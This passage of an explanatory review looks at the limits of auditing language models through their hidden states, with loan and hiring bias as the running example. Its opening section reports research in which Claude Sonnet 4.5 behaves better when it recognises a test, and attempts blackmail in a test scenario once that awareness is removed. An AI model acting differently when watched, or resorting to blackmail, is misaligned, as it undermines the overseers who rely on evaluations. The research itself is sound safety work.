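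Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparisons, for example between two versions of an evaluation. These comparisons are most reliable when the responses are similar in length and content, because the share of relevant tokens in a response affects the result.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another experiment, which used a similar blackmail scenario to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts differently when it is aware of being tested. The researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake," "fictional" and "scenario" from the model's hidden states. The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

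This is evidence that the model used those representations and that some of its good behavior in the test depended on them. In most runs it still refused, often on ethical grounds. The main text reports no comparison with removing an equal number of unrelated words, so some of the change could come from damage to the model's reasoning. Also, Sonnet 4.5 usually stated its suspicion openly, so the experiment doesn't show how much unverbalized awareness affects behavior.

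### Who can run these audits

Anyone who can download a model's weights can read its hidden states. Sheshadri and colleagues released their flawed models, as did Wang and colleagues, and Anthropic released natural-language autoencoders already trained for several open models, along with the training code. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of the research on planted flaws. Cost is still an obstacle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

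Outsiders normally see only the text of a commercial model's answers, which rules out probes, lenses, verbalizers and edits to hidden states. Limited access can also rule out some of the best methods that don't use hidden states, such as having the model continue raw text or write the user's next message. These methods require control over the prompt's format, which a commercial interface may not allow.

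A developer can give selected outside evaluators more access than ordinary customers have. To check a finding like the one about Mythos Preview, an evaluator would need the original conversation and a way to rerun the model, read its hidden states and change them. Tracing the Russian replies to their source also required access to the training data, which doesn't come with downloadable weights.

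## Theoretical limits on explaining a decision from hidden states

Even an auditor with a model's weights, hidden states and training data would face limits on what they can show, for four main reasons. A bias is a pattern across decisions, so no single hidden state contains it. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. If the translation from hidden states to concepts can be arbitrarily complex, almost any explanation will fit. Some methods find convincing structure even in networks that have learned nothing.

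### A bias is a comparison

Suppose an auditor has every hidden state from a model's processing of one loan application but can't run the model again. The hidden states determine the decision and may encode the applicant's race. But whether race affected the decision depends on what the later layers would have done with different hidden states, which the saved states don't show.

If the auditor can rerun the model on a changed input, causal mediation analysis measures how much of the resulting change in output passes through a particular part of the model. In the standard example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through aspirin, the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method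 to gender bias in GPT-2, with parts of the network as mediators.

One of their prompts was "The nurse said that." They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she," which was 3.1% / 22.4%, or 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man," the ratio rose to 13.1. Let $y$ be this ratio, and let $z$ be the state of the mediator. The three effects are

$$\text{total} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,z_{\text{nurse}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1.$$

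The total effect here is about 93. The direct effect is the change in the output when "nurse" is replaced with "man" but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change when "nurse" stays but the mediator is given the value it would have had with "man." Each effect is then averaged over many prompts.

If the mediator is all the hidden states at one layer, the later layers receive nothing else, so inserting every state from the "man" prompt produces exactly the output for "man." The indirect effect then equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero. This is true of any change to any prompt, so saying that the hidden states carry a bias is trivial. To make an informative claim, researchers have to identify a smaller part and show that it carries more of the effect than comparable parts do.

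Vig and colleagues did this for attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention part. They used prompts with a pronoun that could refer to either of two workers, such as a nurse and a farmer. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. But many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the 10 may have matched the full set partly because the researchers left those heads out.

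The total effect also measures more than stereotypes. Even if "he" and "she" were equally likely after "nurse" (a ratio of 1), replacing "nurse" with "man" would still give a total effect of about 12, because "he" is the natural pronoun for a man. Comparing two applicants' names avoids this problem because neither name makes a denial the natural answer.

The first argument is therefore correct, but it only rules out diagnosing bias from a single snapshot, not from experiments that compare cases.

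### Many explanations for one small network

Mediation analysis determines how much of an effect passes through a given component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that this doesn't prove that the mechanism is located there, because another component might be enough to produce the same behavior.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that can be described in terms of loans. Two internal signals, A and B, each copy the same fact about an applicant, and the model denies the loan if either signal is on. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every decision correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. But if a researcher switches A on for an applicant to whom the fact doesn't apply, the model denies the loan, whereas the explanation based on B predicts approval. With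 enough such interventions, researchers can rule out every explanation except the one that includes both signals. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the competing explanations.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, so the researchers asked which gates the network used and where.

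The researchers first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. A circuit counted as perfect if it still gave every correct output with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, requiring its activity to match the gate's output for every combination of inputs. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

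They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out their steps. They tested each possible match with interchange interventions, copying the activity of some neurons from a run on one input into a run on another. A match passed if the network's output always changed exactly as the algorithm's would if the corresponding variable were copied. They found 159 matches that passed, including at least one for each algorithm.

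Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks differ drastically from language models. They also count two explanations as incompatible when they differ only in which neurons run the algorithm, which may not matter to an auditor.

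Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If this also holds for loans, borderline applications, where a name is most likely to change the outcome, would be the hardest to explain uniquely.

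The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems generally work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such documentation could depend on the analyst's choice of settings. Mahale searched GPT-2 for the circuit that completes a sentence with the right person's name, using 15,840 combinations of settings that a competent analyst could defend. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement for the documentation. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

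Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers they pointed to, the statements still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contained real information, but two careful analysts could still write contradictory reports. The circuits tended to succeed on different examples, so unlike those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they were not interchangeable. The study covered only one small model and one task.

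### Maps that can fit anything

Interchange interventions on hidden states require a map $\phi$ that converts a hidden state into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates, $v$, stand for a variable in the proposed algorithm, and the rest, $w$, hold everything else. The researcher takes $v$ from a source input and $w$ from a base input, and converts the combination back into a hidden state:

$$\phi(h) = (v, w), \qquad h' = \phi^{-1}\left(v_{\text{source}},\, w_{\text{base}}\right).$$

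If the network then gives the output that the algorithm predicts, the intervention counts as a success. Distributed alignment search, which Nguyen and Tan used to find a race subspace, normally allows only rotations for $\phi$. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to every network that meets five conditions:

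1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly.

The second condition is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers. Under this condition, a complex enough map can identify the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variable itself and store the result in $v$. The third condition lets the map produce a hidden state that leads to the required output after the swap. The map therefore performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

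For a loan model, such a test could not distinguish an algorithm that never considers race from one that lowers a score because of race and later raises it by the same amount. Both make the same decisions, so both would fit perfectly.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks, including some that did not meet the fifth condition. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Language models with random weights could not do this task, yet a complex map made nearly 100% of the interventions on them succeed. Another task, with only two possible answers, was to compare pairs of inputs. The most complex map reached over 80% on a small network that had not yet been trained to do this.

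Some matches failed even with complex maps. For one algorithm in the comparison task, which copied the first input before computing the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough. The theorem limits what a high score can prove, but it doesn't imply that every search will succeed.

### Structure in untrained networks

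In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysis included many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar results in AI. For example, probes on the hidden states of a randomly initialized BERT model could partly predict whether a movie review was positive.

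Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well as features from trained networks on automatic measures of interpretability. A feature with a clear label is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

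*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same method on a set of null models, which keep the network's architecture but lack the mechanism under study. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_1, \ldots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ null models, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores with } T_b \geq T}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Control tasks, by contrast, keep the trained model and change the labels.

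The paper tested sentiment probes on every layer of a trained BERT model. All beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes of 100 randomly initialized versions of the model. The trained model may still have contained information about sentiment, because even randomly initialized layers pass on information about the words in a review, and a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

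Another experiment used probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The null models kept the original word embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, so they already contained much of the geographic information before the first layer. By the last layers, probes on the trained model clearly outperformed those on the null models, which shows that the trained layers had made location easier for a probe to read.

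The same kind of null model would be useful for probes that detect race from names. If the probe worked equally well with random layers above the original embeddings, the loan model's layers might only be preserving information about the name. Better performance on the real model would mean that its layers had made race easier to read. Vig and colleagues' measure of behavior passed a similar check, with a total effect for the profession prompts of 112 in the small GPT-2 and 0.12 in a randomly initialized version.

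The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. Researchers would first say which questions $q$ it has to answer and how often each kind should count, a choice they write as a distribution $\mu$. They would also say which explanations $e$ they allow, and how they measure the error $D$ between the network's answer $a(q)$ and the explanation's answer $S_e(q)$. The best explanation minimizes the average error:

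$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\left(a(q),\, S_e(q)\right)\right].$$

For a loan model, the questions could include how the decision changes when the name is different or when a researcher neutralizes the race direction. If several explanations have the same error, the researchers should report all of them. Comparing the explanations with null models doesn't show which one is right, because in the example with two signals, the explanations based on A and on B would both do better than a random network.

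### What simpler maps miss and what they let through

An obvious reply to the theorem on unrestricted maps is to allow only simple ones. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps worked much less well on untrained language models, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But a linear map can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case, at the time, of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable this way. Linear maps may therefore miss little, although researchers who search mainly with linear tools would be unlikely to find such a case.

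Linear maps can also produce false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, invented a rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are." A language model's hidden states have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The researchers trained a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation that joined the two directions. Swapping the supposed "gender" variable then changed the verb, as if the model followed the rule.

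If a hidden state has one direction that separates two groups and another that controls an output, a linear map that joins the two directions provably exists, provided the groups are far enough apart. The direction that controls the output can be one the model normally uses, unlike the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described. In a loan model, such a map could join a direction for gender to one for approval and make the model look biased even if gender never affected its decisions.

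Removing a supposed feature helps check whether the model relies on it. On two-digit addition, the researchers found a variable that seemed to control whether Llama 3.1 8B carried a one. Removing the variable's two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on them, unless other components made up for the loss. The midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring models is less prone to this kind of false positive, because they didn't train its directions to produce a particular decision.

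### Predictions for new cases

Another reply is to require that an explanation predict cases that were not used to find it. The complex maps of Sutter and colleagues worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary split between training and test data would not have revealed this failure. For a loan model, the new cases should therefore include unfamiliar names, different prompt formats and previously unused interventions.

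Under this requirement, an explanation of any single decision remains uncertain, because the tests concern a general rule. The tests also can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

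### Useful without being unique

Another option is to accept an explanation that may not be the only correct one, as long as it helps people predict or control the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) take this view of sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and in one case only 30% of the features were shared. They suggest treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model uses.

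This is enough for a developer who wants to close a hiring gap, because the developer can test whether an edit closes it. But the developer can no longer claim to have found the reason for a decision, which a rejected applicant may want to know. The AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the decision's main elements. An applicant may not care whether that explanation refers to early or late layers, but whether it refers to race or to the county matters a great deal.

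As a compromise, an auditor can report only what all the well-fitting explanations have in common. If they involve different neurons but all require information about race to predict the decisions, the auditor has good evidence that the model uses race, even though the mechanism remains unknown. But nobody can list every explanation of a large model, so someone might still find one that doesn't involve race.
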